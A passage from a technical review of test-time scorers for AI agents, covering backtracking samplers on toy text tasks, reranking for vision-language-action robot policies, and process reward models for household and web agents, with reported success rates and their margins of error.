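| Reranking, 32 candidates | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Steps are sampled candidates for reranking and moves for VGB. Momentum makes the walk change direction less often.

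Backtracking raised the share of valid completions from 58% to 93% with the same scorer. Reranking with eight candidates did better, and took about a third as many steps as plain VGB. But its outputs were less varied, and with 32 candidates it produced only one valid string, repeatedly. Accuracy also fell between 8 and 32 candidates, perhaps because a larger set more often includes a bad token that the scorer overrates. For an agent that has to fix a bug only once, 97.5% accuracy with little variety is better than 93.2% with a lot. These figures come from a single opening and completions of only 17 tokens, so they don't show how reranking performs on long runs.

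The same task gives some evidence that scorers can detect mistakes soon after they happen. On an opening where weighted sampling succeeded about half the time, the first mistake most often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8. The average score dropped quickly afterwards, well before the end of the string.

In another test, training produced the same kind of late scorer. The strings consisted of blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block depended on whether the number of 1s before it was odd or even. A string passed if all these last bits were 0. The scorers learned to read the last bit much sooner than they learned to predict it from the other bits. Before they could predict it, weighted sampling had a 50% chance of getting each block wrong, so with ten blocks only about one attempt in 1,000 passed. VGB found passing strings faster, and its advantage grew with the length of the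 string.

In the Python experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and weighted sampling both used the true reward at the last token, so Rohatgi and colleagues compared only the mix of valid outputs. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for weighted sampling. Their errors for the types of object in the lists were about equal (0.017 and 0.016), as were their shares of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%).

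In a separate comparison on this task, VGB produced valid test cases more often than weighted sampling when the scorer used information from all the tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the model's internal state at the latest token. Backtracking therefore depends on a scorer that can still detect earlier mistakes.

### Picking the top candidate

The proofs about accumulating error concern weighted sampling and don't directly apply to reranking, which always executes the highest-scoring action. Reranking can do better, as it did on the brackets, but it can also do much worse, even with exact values.

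Rohatgi and colleagues give an example, shown here for 20-bit strings. If the first bit is 1, the reward is 1/512 whatever follows. If it is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A base model that writes random bits gets those ten zeros once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the exact score, which is the expected reward, is 1/512 after a 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. Reranking almost always picks the 1 and gets a reward of about 0.002. Weighted sampling picks the 0 a third of the time and then uses the exact scores to reach the full reward.

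If the reranked agent had started with a 0, it could usually have found the ten zeros too. It rejects that start because the scorer measures what the base policy would achieve alone, as with the code rewrite in the previous section. Beam search, which keeps several of the best partial strings at each step, doesn't help here unless it keeps a very large number of them.

Many scorers estimate only whether a step looks correct, not its value. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a mathematics problem on which beam search with such a scorer kept expanding a recurrence. Each step was correct, but the search never reached the argument that solves the problem. In another case, the scorer favoured a misreading of the question and led the search to a wrong answer, although a majority vote over the base model's samples gave the right one.

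### Taking actions back

With exact values, about half of VGB's moves in the middle of a text are deletions, and it needed 393 moves to write 17 tokens in the bracket task. Deleting a token is easy, but an agent using VGB would have to undo real actions, which many environments don't allow.

In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) show how much the ability to go back can matter, using an example where each step moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls into a dead end. A system that can return to its last good state needs an average of 40 step attempts to complete a 20-step path, while one that can't go back completes the path about once in a million runs.

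In this example, reranking can replace backtracking if the scorer detects the dead end before the agent enters it. With eight candidates per step, the agent then completes the path about 92% of the time. If the scorer detects the dead end only afterwards, as the late scorer does, reranking is no better than a single attempt without reranking.

Azarmehr and colleagues also prove that the best strategy never has to undo more than the latest step, so an agent would need only a reliable way to reverse its last action, not a full history of saved states. But their proof requires knowing the exact average number of steps remaining from each state. They show that estimates that are off by a small percentage can be inadequate if the errors fall in the worst places.

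*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that extends many partial texts in parallel, drops those with low scores and duplicates those with high scores. The paper proves guarantees similar to VGB's for this method, which never goes back to delete part of a text. For an agent, this would require many copies of the environment and a way to duplicate one in the middle of a run.

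Their experiments also suggest caution in applying this theory to success rates. The method beat whole-run selection with the same number of samples on most of the mathematics problems. But scorers that were closer to the true values by the theory's measure didn't give higher accuracy, and often gave lower.

Agents can also backtrack while they are still drafting a plan. Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend VGB to images and to movement plans for several robots, and found that planning succeeded more often with more computation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to models that can rewrite any position in a text, but leaves SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, to future work. In both cases the revisions happen before anything is final, so they can improve a plan but can't reverse an action the agent has already taken.

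## Robot arms: scorers trained on demonstrations and scorers trained on the robot's own runs

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most of these models output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, and the robot executes all or part of it before the model receives new camera images.

When a robot policy proposes movements in chunks, reranking compares whole chunks, so a run has far fewer decisions than movements. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) allowed a simulated robot up to 520 movements per run. The robot executed eight movements from each chunk, so a run had at most 65 decisions.

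Developers usually train robot-arm policies by behaviour cloning, which makes drift a risk. Since 2025 several groups have added scorers to these policies, and most report higher success rates. Scorers trained on demonstrations learn only from states that an expert reached, while those trained on the policy's own runs also learn from the states that follow the policy's mistakes.

### Closeness to the expert's action

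In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) built a scorer from a dataset of more than 40,000 recorded runs of a real robot arm.

1. Take a state from a demonstration and sample several actions from a policy.
2. Group similar actions together and keep one from each group.
3. Compare every pair of the remaining actions, and label the one closer to the expert's recorded action as the better of the two.
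4. Train a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to give the better action the higher score.

This produced 20 million labelled pairs without human judgements. An action is seven numbers (three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper), and its closeness to the expert's action is measured by the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of numbers.

When the robot is in use, the base policy, an open model called OpenVLA, samples a few actions. A majority vote among them decides whether the gripper opens or closes. The system then fits a Gaussian distribution to their movement and rotation values, draws new candidates from it, and executes the one with the highest score. Drawing from a Gaussian takes much less computation than running the policy again, so the system can produce and score 16 candidates in about 650 milliseconds, 41% less time than if the policy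 sampled them all. That still limits the robot to about 1.5 decisions per second, which Kwok and colleagues note may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

The vote also limits which errors the scorer can correct. If most of the sampled actions close the gripper too early, every candidate does too.

On four tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator designed to match a real robot arm, the success rate rose by 9 percentage points to 47.5%. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, instructions and distractions, it rose from 35% to 60%. Each of these rates comes from only 40 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 46 points. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer simulated tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove, success rose from 49.8% to 56.5% over 500 trials.

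In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran RoboMonkey on SIMPLER with eight candidates and found a smaller gain, from 37.0% to 40.5%. Their own scorer reached 55.0%. It learned from pairs labelled in the same way, but it also received depth information and reasoned about object positions before scoring.

More candidates helped only up to a point. With Zhao and colleagues' scorer, success on SIMPLER rose from 37% with one candidate to 55% with eight, but only to 56% with 32. Kwok and colleagues had found that adding candidates kept helping for much longer in an idealised test. They drew up to 10,000 actions in each of 1,000 demonstration states and always picked the one closest to the expert's. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of samples and was 59% lower at 10,000. But a real scorer doesn't have the expert's action to compare with. In the same test, picking the closest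 of just over 100 completely random actions beat OpenVLA's single best guess, so much of the improvement comes from covering the space of possible actions densely.

The labels directly cover only states that appear in the demonstrations, because each label is measured from an expert action. If the gripper knocks over a cup and no demonstration shows this, the scorer has to extrapolate from scenes with upright cups. A person could supply corrections in such states, but this method is meant to avoid human labelling. The scorer therefore learns from the same states and expert actions as behaviour cloning, with few examples of recovery.

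Closeness to the expert's movement is also an imperfect measure of value in familiar states. Approaching a mug from the other side may work just as well, even though it is far from what the expert did. A movement that stops a centimetre short may be very close to the expert's but miss the handle.

Kwok and colleagues conclude from the real-robot trials that their scorer is much less sensitive than the base policy to changes from the training data. The trials support this for new objects and instructions, which are unfamiliar from the first step, but not for drift, where the robot's own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. A scorer may rank grasps well for an unfamiliar hammer on a tidy table and still rank actions badly after the robot has dropped a familiar hammer behind the basket.

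### Familiarity and confidence

A scorer can also target drift directly by preferring actions that resemble the demonstrations. *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called TACO, which estimates how often the demonstrations contain something like the current observation, instruction and candidate chunk.

The estimate comes from a small network trained to predict a random list of +1s and −1s assigned to each training example. If an example occurs once, the network can memorise its list, and the average squared entry of its prediction is 1. If the same example occurs 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is their average. The +1s and −1s mostly cancel, so the average squared entry is about 1/100. Small values in the prediction therefore mean that the example is familiar. Real camera images never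 repeat exactly, so the network has to generalise across similar ones.

TACO executes the candidate with the highest estimated count. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that actions common in the demonstrations are more likely to succeed. In a familiar state, this should keep the robot close to what the demonstrators did. After an error, though, every candidate may have a low count, and the ranking then depends on how the network extrapolates. A recovery that the demonstrators rarely needed could score worse than a common movement that no longer makes sense.

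In Yang and colleagues' own tests, TACO raised OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-Long from 54.0% to 60.0%, a gain close to RoboMonkey's but with a far smaller scorer. With π0.5, a stronger policy from the company Physical Intelligence, success rose from 94.8% to 96.6%. The whole net gain came from the moka pot task, where success rose from 68% to 86%, since the changes on the other nine tasks cancel out. On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks rose by 16 points.

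In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from TACO on LIBERO-Long. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 83.5% of the time without TACO and between 83.0% and 85.0% with it, depending on the number of candidates. But they fitted the familiarity estimate to the policy's own runs, including failed ones, so it measured resemblance to what the policy usually does, including its usual mistakes. They also used a different kind of network for the estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original version, which learns from demonstrations.

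*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MG-Select, a method that needs no trained scorer. It compares the policy's predictions with those the policy makes when the instruction, the readings of the arm's position, or both are hidden. It treats the candidate whose predictions differ most as the most confident choice.

Jang and colleagues tested this on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with π0-FAST, a version of π0. It raised the success rate from 30.9% to 32.0% for a policy trained on 30 demonstrations per task. With 300 demonstrations, the rate barely changed, from 61.2% to 61.3%. The gains reached 8 points when they also retrained the policy to cope with hidden inputs, but part of that improvement may come from the retraining.

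Choosing actions by the policy's confidence works poorly when the policy is confident in wrong actions. When Park and colleagues adapted MG-Select to the original π0, which doesn't output the probabilities the method needs, success on RoboCasa fell from 32.2% to 28.6%. Choosing a candidate at random gave 33.0%. But with π0.5, the same adaptation raised success from 43.1% to 51.3%.

### Learning from the policy's own failures

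*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (Attarian, Vyse and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem to show that demonstrations can leave out information about risk. A point has to cross a wall through a wide gap or a narrow one. The demonstrations use both gaps equally often and always succeed, so they don't show that the narrow gap is riskier. The cloned policy, with some noise added to its movements, succeeded in 59% of 1,000 runs, and most of its failures happened at the narrow gap. A scorer trained on those runs learned to prefer the wide gap, and using it to choose among 30 candidates raised success to 90%.

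The policy attempts the task many times, and every step gets a label recording whether its run succeeded. The scorer then learns to predict the label from the state and action. With enough data, its prediction approaches the action-value Q.

The robot's own runs contain states that no expert would reach. If the robot drops a block, picks it up again and finishes the task, the second grasp gets a success label. Demonstrations selected for quality contain few such recoveries.

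Attarian and colleagues also tested directly whether it matters which policy's runs the scorer learns from. They trained one policy on demonstrations from people of mixed skill and another on demonstrations from skilled people only. They trained a separate scorer on each policy's runs, then used each scorer to choose among ten candidates from either policy. The tasks were passing a hammer between two arms and fitting a square part over a peg.

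| Task and base policy | No reranking | Scorer from the other policy's runs | Scorer from its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer, mixed-skill demonstrations | 56.6% | 54.3% | 62.7% |
| Square part, mixed-skill demonstrations | 78.2% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Square part, skilled demonstrations | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

For the two mixed-skill policies, only the scorer trained on the policy's own runs clearly helped. Attarian and colleagues conclude that runs from another policy are unsuitable, but the last row doesn't fit this well, because the borrowed scorer nearly matched the policy's own. The borrowed scorer was trained on runs from the weaker policy, which contain more failures to learn from.

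The difference was larger with V-GPS, an earlier scorer trained on a large, general robot dataset. On 11 LIBERO tasks that were difficult for π0.5, V-GPS lowered average success from 25.5% to 17.2%, while a scorer trained on π0.5's own runs raised it to 56.3%. The comparison favours the second scorer because it was trained on 3,000 runs of each of these tasks, while V-GPS was probably not trained on them at all. Reranking with V-GPS also did worse than the base policy alone in tests by Kwok and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, although all three groups were promoting rival methods.

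Labelling every step with the final result is crude, because a perfect grasp gets a failure label if the robot drops the block at the end. Most steps also provide little information about how to choose between candidates, because the policy would do nearly the same thing whichever one it executed. Park and colleagues designed DIVER to focus on the steps where the choice matters.

1. Collect runs of the unchanged policy and label each step with the result of its run.
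2. In every state visited, sample 32 candidate chunks and measure how much they differ in the policy's internal representation.
3. Express this spread as a number z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that run.
4. Give the step a weight of e^(0.5z), limited to between 0.4 and 2.5, and train a small network to predict the labels with these weights.

A step whose spread is one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 1.65, and a step one standard deviation below average gets 0.61. Steps where the arm moves through empty space typically get low weights, and steps just before a grasp typically get high ones.

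Park and colleagues tested this measure, the spread among candidates, in 500 simulated states. In each state, they tried every candidate, let the base policy finish the run, and calculated how much better the best candidate did than a random one. That improvement had a correlation of 0.49 with the spread, so disagreement among candidates is a useful but rough sign that the choice matters.

The table shows their main simulation results, as success rates in percent. They used 32 candidates on LIBERO-Long and 16 on RoboCasa.

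| Selection method | LIBERO-Long, π0 | LIBERO-Long, π0.5 | RoboCasa, π0 | RoboCasa, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 83.5 | 93.5 | 32.2 | 43.1 |
| Random candidate | – | – | 33.0 | 44.1 |
| MG-Select, adapted | 86.3 | 96.8 | 28.6 | 51.3 |
| TACO, fitted to own runs | 85.0 | 95.7 | 32.7 | 43.9 |
| Own-run scorer, equal weights | – | – | 34.9 | 50.6 |
| DIVER | 89.3 | 97.5 | 38.1 | 54.7 |

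Picking a candidate at random is equivalent to using the base policy alone, so the roughly one-point differences between those two rows are noise. The equal-weights row shows that, with π0.5, most of DIVER's gain comes from learning from the policy's own runs, and the weighting adds about 4 points. With π0, learning from those runs and the weighting contribute about equally.

For a single pass through RoboCasa's 360 test episodes, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 7 points, and averaging over three random seeds narrows it somewhat. DIVER's gain of 11.6 points with π0.5 is well outside that margin, but MG-Select's drop of 3.6 points with π0 could be chance. On LIBERO-Long with π0, DIVER's success rate rose steadily from 84.0% with four candidates to 86.3% with eight, 87.5% with 16 and 89.3% with 32, which is stronger evidence for DIVER than the comparison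 at 32 candidates alone.

Park and colleagues ran 96 episodes with each method on a real robot arm, across four tasks. The base policy succeeded in 56, the scorer with equal weights in 63, and DIVER in 69. DIVER's gain over the base policy is 13.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.8 and a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 27. DIVER's six extra successes over the equal-weight scorer are well within sampling error.

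Hsieh and colleagues provide stronger real-robot evidence for the same kind of scorer. They trained a small network on the results of π0.5's earlier runs and used it to choose between two candidates. On three real tasks, successes rose from 67 to 101 out of 150, a gain of about 23 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 34. One task, taking a cube out of a drawer and closing the drawer, showed no significant improvement when tested separately.

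In simulation, the scorer raised the success rate by only 3.5 points, from 78.8% to 82.3% over 600 episodes, and random selection gave 77.5%. If the episodes are independent, the margin of error on that gain is about 4.5 points. The scorer increased the median time per decision only slightly, from 681 to 718 milliseconds. When GPT-6 chose between the candidates, a decision took 7.4 seconds and average success was no higher.

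The best-performing version also used observations and actions from up to three previous decisions. Without them, simulated success was 2 points lower, at 80.3%. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this history helps the scorer detect failed attempts and avoid repeating them. That would help the robot recover from mistakes, but a 2-point difference is too small to show that the history has this effect.

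Reranking can still take the robot into states that are rare in the scorer's training runs. With N candidates, it can make any action at most N times as likely as under the base policy. With ten candidates, a particular sequence of five choices can therefore become up to 100,000 times as likely. Attarian and colleagues leave repeated retraining on the reranked robot's runs to future work. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) uses runs chosen by a scorer to retrain the policy itself.

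### Candidates that share a mistake

Robot policies can miss good actions because their samples are too similar. Attarian and colleagues found that policies trained on a single task sometimes became almost deterministic, so ten candidates were little better than one. They stopped training early to preserve some variety, although this made the base policy slightly worse. Jang and colleagues saw the same problem in vision-language-action models that had memorised their demonstrations.

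One of Attarian and colleagues' results suggests how much success rates can suffer when the scorer only chooses among the policy's candidates. On the 11 difficult LIBERO tasks, choosing among ten candidates gave 56.3% success. When they used the same scorer to push the action towards a higher score while the policy was still generating it, success reached 75.3%. On the task of placing a white bowl on top of a cabinet, it rose from 35.5% to 84.5%. The scorer could therefore guide the robot to good actions that were rarely or never among the ten candidates. On two simulated tasks with camera input, though, choosing among candidates worked at least as well.

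Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*, tested when more varied candidate actions help. They took the 1,024 hardest demonstration states, where π0's action was furthest from the expert's, and the 1,024 easiest, where it was closest, then measured how near the best candidate came to the expert's action. Methods that forced more variety reduced the error most in the hard states but were among the worst in the easy ones.

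Their system therefore uses the base policy's own samples until a failure detector predicts trouble. It then blends the policy's actions with those of a small second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to produce different candidates. In one real task, the robot had to put a roll of tape into a toolbox. The base policy's samples grasped the tape accurately but often hit the side of the box, and the blended actions lifted it higher. Average success across their real-robot tasks was 17.5 points higher than with the strongest alternative.

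This addresses blind spots by changing where the candidates come from, which goes beyond ordinary reranking. In addition, all the measurements of variety come from demonstration data, so they cover states where the policy disagrees with the expert, but not the states it reaches after acting on that disagreement.

### Longer tasks and the missing measure of drift

Zhao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison by task length. They tested one scorer on all four parts of LIBERO, three with shorter tasks and one, LIBERO-Long, with longer tasks. Reranking improved π0-FAST slightly more on the long tasks, but the policy also failed much more often there without reranking, so there were more failures to prevent. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed before and after reranking, and the share of failures that reranking removed.

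| Part of LIBERO | OpenVLA, failures | Share removed | π0-FAST, failures | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 → 7.0 | 54% | 7.8 → 1.6 | 79% |
| Object | 34.8 → 24.1 | 31% | 6.3 → 1.8 | 71% |
| Goal | 25.6 → 21.9 | 14% | 8.2 → 1.9 | 77% |
| Long | 46.9 → 46.3 | 1% | 25.0 → 17.9 | 28% |

With both policies, reranking removed the smallest share of failures on the long tasks. Some decline is expected even without drift, since a longer run has more chances to fail. But if every mistake were fatal and reranking cut the rate of mistakes by the same factor on all tasks, the results on the three shorter parts would imply a success rate of 92 to 94% for π0-FAST on LIBERO-Long. The actual rate was 82.1%. The scorer may be less accurate in the states that long runs reach, or the long tasks may contain harder decisions. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the success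 rates alone.

The other studies provide less evidence about the effect of task length. Yang and colleagues report particularly notable gains on long real-robot tasks, but the two tasks they cite improved by 25 and 15 points, compared with an average of 16 across all five tasks. In Hsieh and colleagues' real-robot tests, the only single-stage task, placing a plush toy on a plate, improved the most, by 30 points. The two tasks that also involved closing a door or drawer improved by 14 and 24 points.

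Park and colleagues' results can't be compared by length. RoboCasa's tasks each involve a single skill, but π0's successful runs averaged about 328 steps there, compared with 266 on LIBERO-Long. Kwok, Attarian, Jang, Tan and their respective colleagues don't break their results down by length.

None of these studies measured how far the robot's states moved from the demonstrations during a run, or how often it recovered after a mistake. The closest evidence is Attarian and colleagues' plot of the paths in the toy problem with two gaps. With reranking, the point went through the safer gap more often. It also strayed less, since the paths through each gap were grouped much more tightly.

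The evidence from real robots is limited to individual observations. In a task that involved picking up a pen, Yang and colleagues saw the base policy switch back and forth between two ways of grasping it and then fail, and TACO largely eliminated this behavior. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that their base policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy, while the robot with reranking kept moving towards it. In both cases reranking prevented an error that could have led to others, but neither case shows a robot recovering from an error it had already made.

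Researchers could use TACO's familiarity estimate to help measure how quickly runs drift from the demonstrations, recording it at every step with and without reranking. The reranking would need a different scorer, because TACO selects actions for high familiarity and would make its own runs look better on this measure.

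## Household, shopping and web tasks: process reward models for language agents

Process reward models come from research on solving math problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, then trained a scorer to predict whether each step was correct. Picking the solution it rated highest solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than picking with a scorer trained only on final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with automatic ones. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Both groups used their scorers for whole-run selection, choosing among finished solutions.

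Whether an agent's action was right often depends on what happens next, unlike a step in a proof, which is right or wrong regardless. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the quality of an action from how the run ends. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then uses the browser's back button. That mistake did almost no harm, but buying the wrong product may be impossible to undo. The agent also sees only one page or one part of a room at a time, and it can't be sure what an action will do until it has taken it.

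These differences make the any-of-eight rule a poor fit for reranking. In the earlier example of a coding agent choosing between two files, the base policy fixes the bug 80% of the time from the right file and 40% of the time from the wrong one. With eight attempts from either file, at least one would succeed more than 98% of the time, so the rule would almost always label both files "good". *Math-Shepherd* also describes using the fraction of attempts that succeed, which estimates the action-value Q and separates the two files.

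### Learning from imagined failures

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested reranking on simulated household tasks, such as finding a sports object and putting it on the counter. The policy chooses actions like "navigate to the table" or "pick up the apple", and the simulator handles the movements. Most of the experiments use a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model as the policy and a second copy of the same model as the scorer.

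Singhi and colleagues trained the policy by behaviour cloning on successful runs. Because these runs contain no examples of wrong actions, the team's method, VeGAS, adds invented failures for the scorer to learn from.

1. Take a successful run and give it to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.
2. Ask o3 to rewrite the run with a plausible mistake, such as picking up an orange instead of an apple, or trying to put something in a cabinet without opening it.
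3. Have o3 judge every action in both versions, with an explanation and a final yes or no.
4. Train the scorer to reproduce these judgements, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

The mistake has to start in the agent's understanding of the task or its plan, and the agent must not seem to notice it. In one example, an agent that should put a glass vase on a table instead looks for a wine bottle, picks it up, finds a table and leaves the bottle there. o3 marked all four actions wrong. Even looking for a table was wrong, because the agent was carrying the wrong object.

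These invented runs include the states that follow a mistake, which demonstrations leave out. But o3 writes the runs without executing anything in the simulator, and its instructions call for mistakes, not recoveries. The scorer can learn that carrying the bottle to a table is wrong, but its training data probably includes few examples of an agent putting the bottle down and fetching the vase. The data also contains no runs of the policy that the scorer will rerank, and Singhi and colleagues did not retrain the scorer after reranking changed which states the agent reached.

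At every step the policy proposes 16 actions, each with written reasoning. The scorer judges each one five times, and the agent executes the action with the largest share of yes verdicts. This takes 96 model calls per step instead of one, but many of them run in parallel, so the time per step rises only from 3 to 8 seconds.

The scorer improved success only after the special training. On LangR, a set of 800 test tasks in the Habitat simulator, average success was 65% without reranking, 64% with the untrained scorer and 71% with the trained one. On EB-ALFRED, 300 tasks in another simulator, the figures were 44%, 44% and 49%. Singhi and colleagues tried only small models as untrained scorers, and much stronger untrained models do help in terminal work.

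The paper's headline figure is a 36% relative gain on LangR tasks that involve moving every object of some type. Success rose from 25% to 34% on 100 tasks, which is within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on tasks that involve moving three objects, where success rose from 64% to 82% even though the training tasks had involved moving only two.

EB-ALFRED separates short tasks, which take fewer than 15 actions, from long ones. The table shows success rates in percent before and after reranking. The last three policies had no training on these tasks and used the scorer built for the first policy.

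| Base policy | Short tasks | Long tasks | All six groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 62 → 67 | 22 → 34 | 44 → 49 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 62 → 67 | 28 → 25 | 48 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 28 → 45 | 12 → 15 | 30 → 38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 → 30 | 0 → 2 | 19 → 23 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 32 → 38 | 10 → 27 | 24 → 35 |

The rise from 22% to 34% is weak evidence that reranking helps most on long tasks, because with only 50 tasks in each group it amounts to six more successes, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. With Gemma-3-4B, success on long tasks fell slightly. Averaged over the five policies, reranking added about 6 points on long tasks and 8 on short ones. It removed about 7% of the failures on long tasks and 13% on short ones. On the LIBERO robot tasks, reranking also removed the smallest share of failures where the tasks were longest.

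The scorer improved all three larger policies, although it wasn't trained on their runs. For robot arms, Attarian and colleagues found that a scorer trained on another policy's runs often didn't help. A scorer may transfer more easily between policies when actions are described in words than when they are arm movements.

Singhi and colleagues also used o3 to judge how often the candidates on LangR included a correct action. They did so 68% of the time with two candidates, 79% with four and 89% with ten. If every sample in every state had the same chance of being correct, the rate for two candidates would imply a rate of 99.7% for ten. The much lower measured rate implies that in some states the policy almost never proposes a correct action.

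If every decision had to be correct and these states were spread evenly across tasks, even a perfect scorer with ten candidates would complete only about a third of ten-step tasks, far below the 71% that VeGAS achieved with 16 candidates. So either some of the "incorrect" actions must be recoverable, like looking in the wrong place first, or these states must cluster in a few tasks.

Another test raises doubts about how well the scorer would work after an error. Singhi and colleagues found that without its camera image, the scorer did just as well on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED (47.5% instead of 49%). They suggest that the policy's written reasoning already describes the scene. But if that reasoning wrongly states that the robot is holding a book, all 16 candidates may repeat the error, and a scorer that relies on their descriptions can't check it. More encouragingly, in one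 published example, after the robot had failed to pick up a bowl, the scorer rejected a candidate action to place the bowl on a table because the robot's hand was empty.

### Scores from the agent's own runs

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained scorers on what happened in the agent's runs and updated them as the policy changed. The method is called AgentPRM, a name Xi and colleagues later gave to a different method. Choudhury tested it on ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks in which the agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and has at most 30 actions. The policy and the scorer each had 3 billion parameters. Training repeats the following loop.

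1. Let the current policy attempt the training tasks, several times each.
2. For each action in each state, average the final rewards of all the runs that took that action from that state.
3. Train the scorer to predict these averages.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the policy prefer actions with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

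If four runs open the fridge from the same state and three of them succeed, the target for opening the fridge is 0.75. The full formula also discounts later rewards. Because the state includes the whole history, few runs share a state after the early steps. The target for a late action is therefore often the result of a single run, as it was for the robot scorers.

The loop resembles DAgger, but it needs no expert and collects on-policy data for the scorer as well as the policy. Step 4 includes a penalty because the scorer becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the runs the scorer was trained on.

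The table shows success on 134 unfamiliar test games, with and without reranking among 16 candidates.

| Policy | Alone | With reranking | Runs that trained the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 64.9% | 67.9% | Initial policy's |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | Initial policy's |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | Round 1 policy's |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | Round 2 policy's |

With reranking, the agent solved 14 more games after round 1 and four more in each of the other rows, though a difference of four could be chance. Three rounds of training without reranking helped it solve 31 more. After round 1, however, reranking did almost as well as another round of training (84.3% against 85.8%).

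The first scorer helped the round 1 policy much more than the initial policy, although it had learned from the initial policy's runs. The better policy may have proposed better actions for the scorer to choose from. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, Choudhury kept the initial policy and its scorer but prompted the policy during training to consider different strategies. Success after the first round rose from 73.9% to 84%. Taking half of the training states from an expert's runs had a similar effect, raising success to 82%.

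Choudhury trained each new scorer only on runs of the latest policy without reranking, so the scorer still had to rank actions in states that reranking made more common than they were in training.

A variant called InversePRM learns from expert demonstrations when no success signal is available. Its scorer learns to distinguish the expert's steps from those of every earlier version of the learner, so its data also accumulates, as in DAgger. After two rounds the policy solved 86.6% of the games without reranking, compared with 63.4% for behaviour cloning on the same demonstrations. Choudhury's explanation is that cloned policies struggle to recover once they leave the expert's path, while the InversePRM policy learns to correct its mistakes by interacting with the environment. This fits the theory of drift, but the evidence is a difference in success rates, which doesn't show how often either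 policy recovered from a mistake.

### The best continuation instead of the average one

Choudhury's targets measure how well the policy does on average after an action. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, measure how well it does with the best continuation found so far. They let a cloned policy explore several branches from the same state, which produces a tree of runs for each task. They then work backwards from the final rewards with the rule

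Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, usually zero before the end of the run, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers the actions that the policy tried there. The discount γ is 0.9. Suppose that after opening the fridge, one explored continuation succeeded and another failed. Ignoring the discount, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

The maximum suits a reranked agent better in one respect, because it scores each step as if the agent will also choose well at later steps. This makes the scorer less likely to reject a plan like the large code rewrite discussed earlier. But a single lucky success counts in full, which would matter more in environments where the same action can have different results.

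To limit computation, Lin and colleagues branch only in the first three to eight steps of a run, depending on the environment, and stop branching from a run once it has ended with zero reward. This concentrates exploration on promising runs, but it gives the scorer fewer alternatives from which to learn how to recover after a serious mistake. They train the scorer on the cloned policy's runs and expert demonstrations, then keep it fixed.

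### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues argue that a scorer should capture both *promise*, the chance of eventual success after an action (the action-value Q), and *progress*, the change in that chance from one step to the next (the advantage A). If actions have predictable effects and rewards come only at the end, the value of the current state equals the action-value of the previous step, so progress is Q at this step minus Q at the previous one.

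The scorer outputs a single number, M_t, for step t. If Q̂_t is the target for that step, the training loss is

½(M_t − Q̂_t)² + β[(M_t − M_(t−1)) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_(t−1))]²

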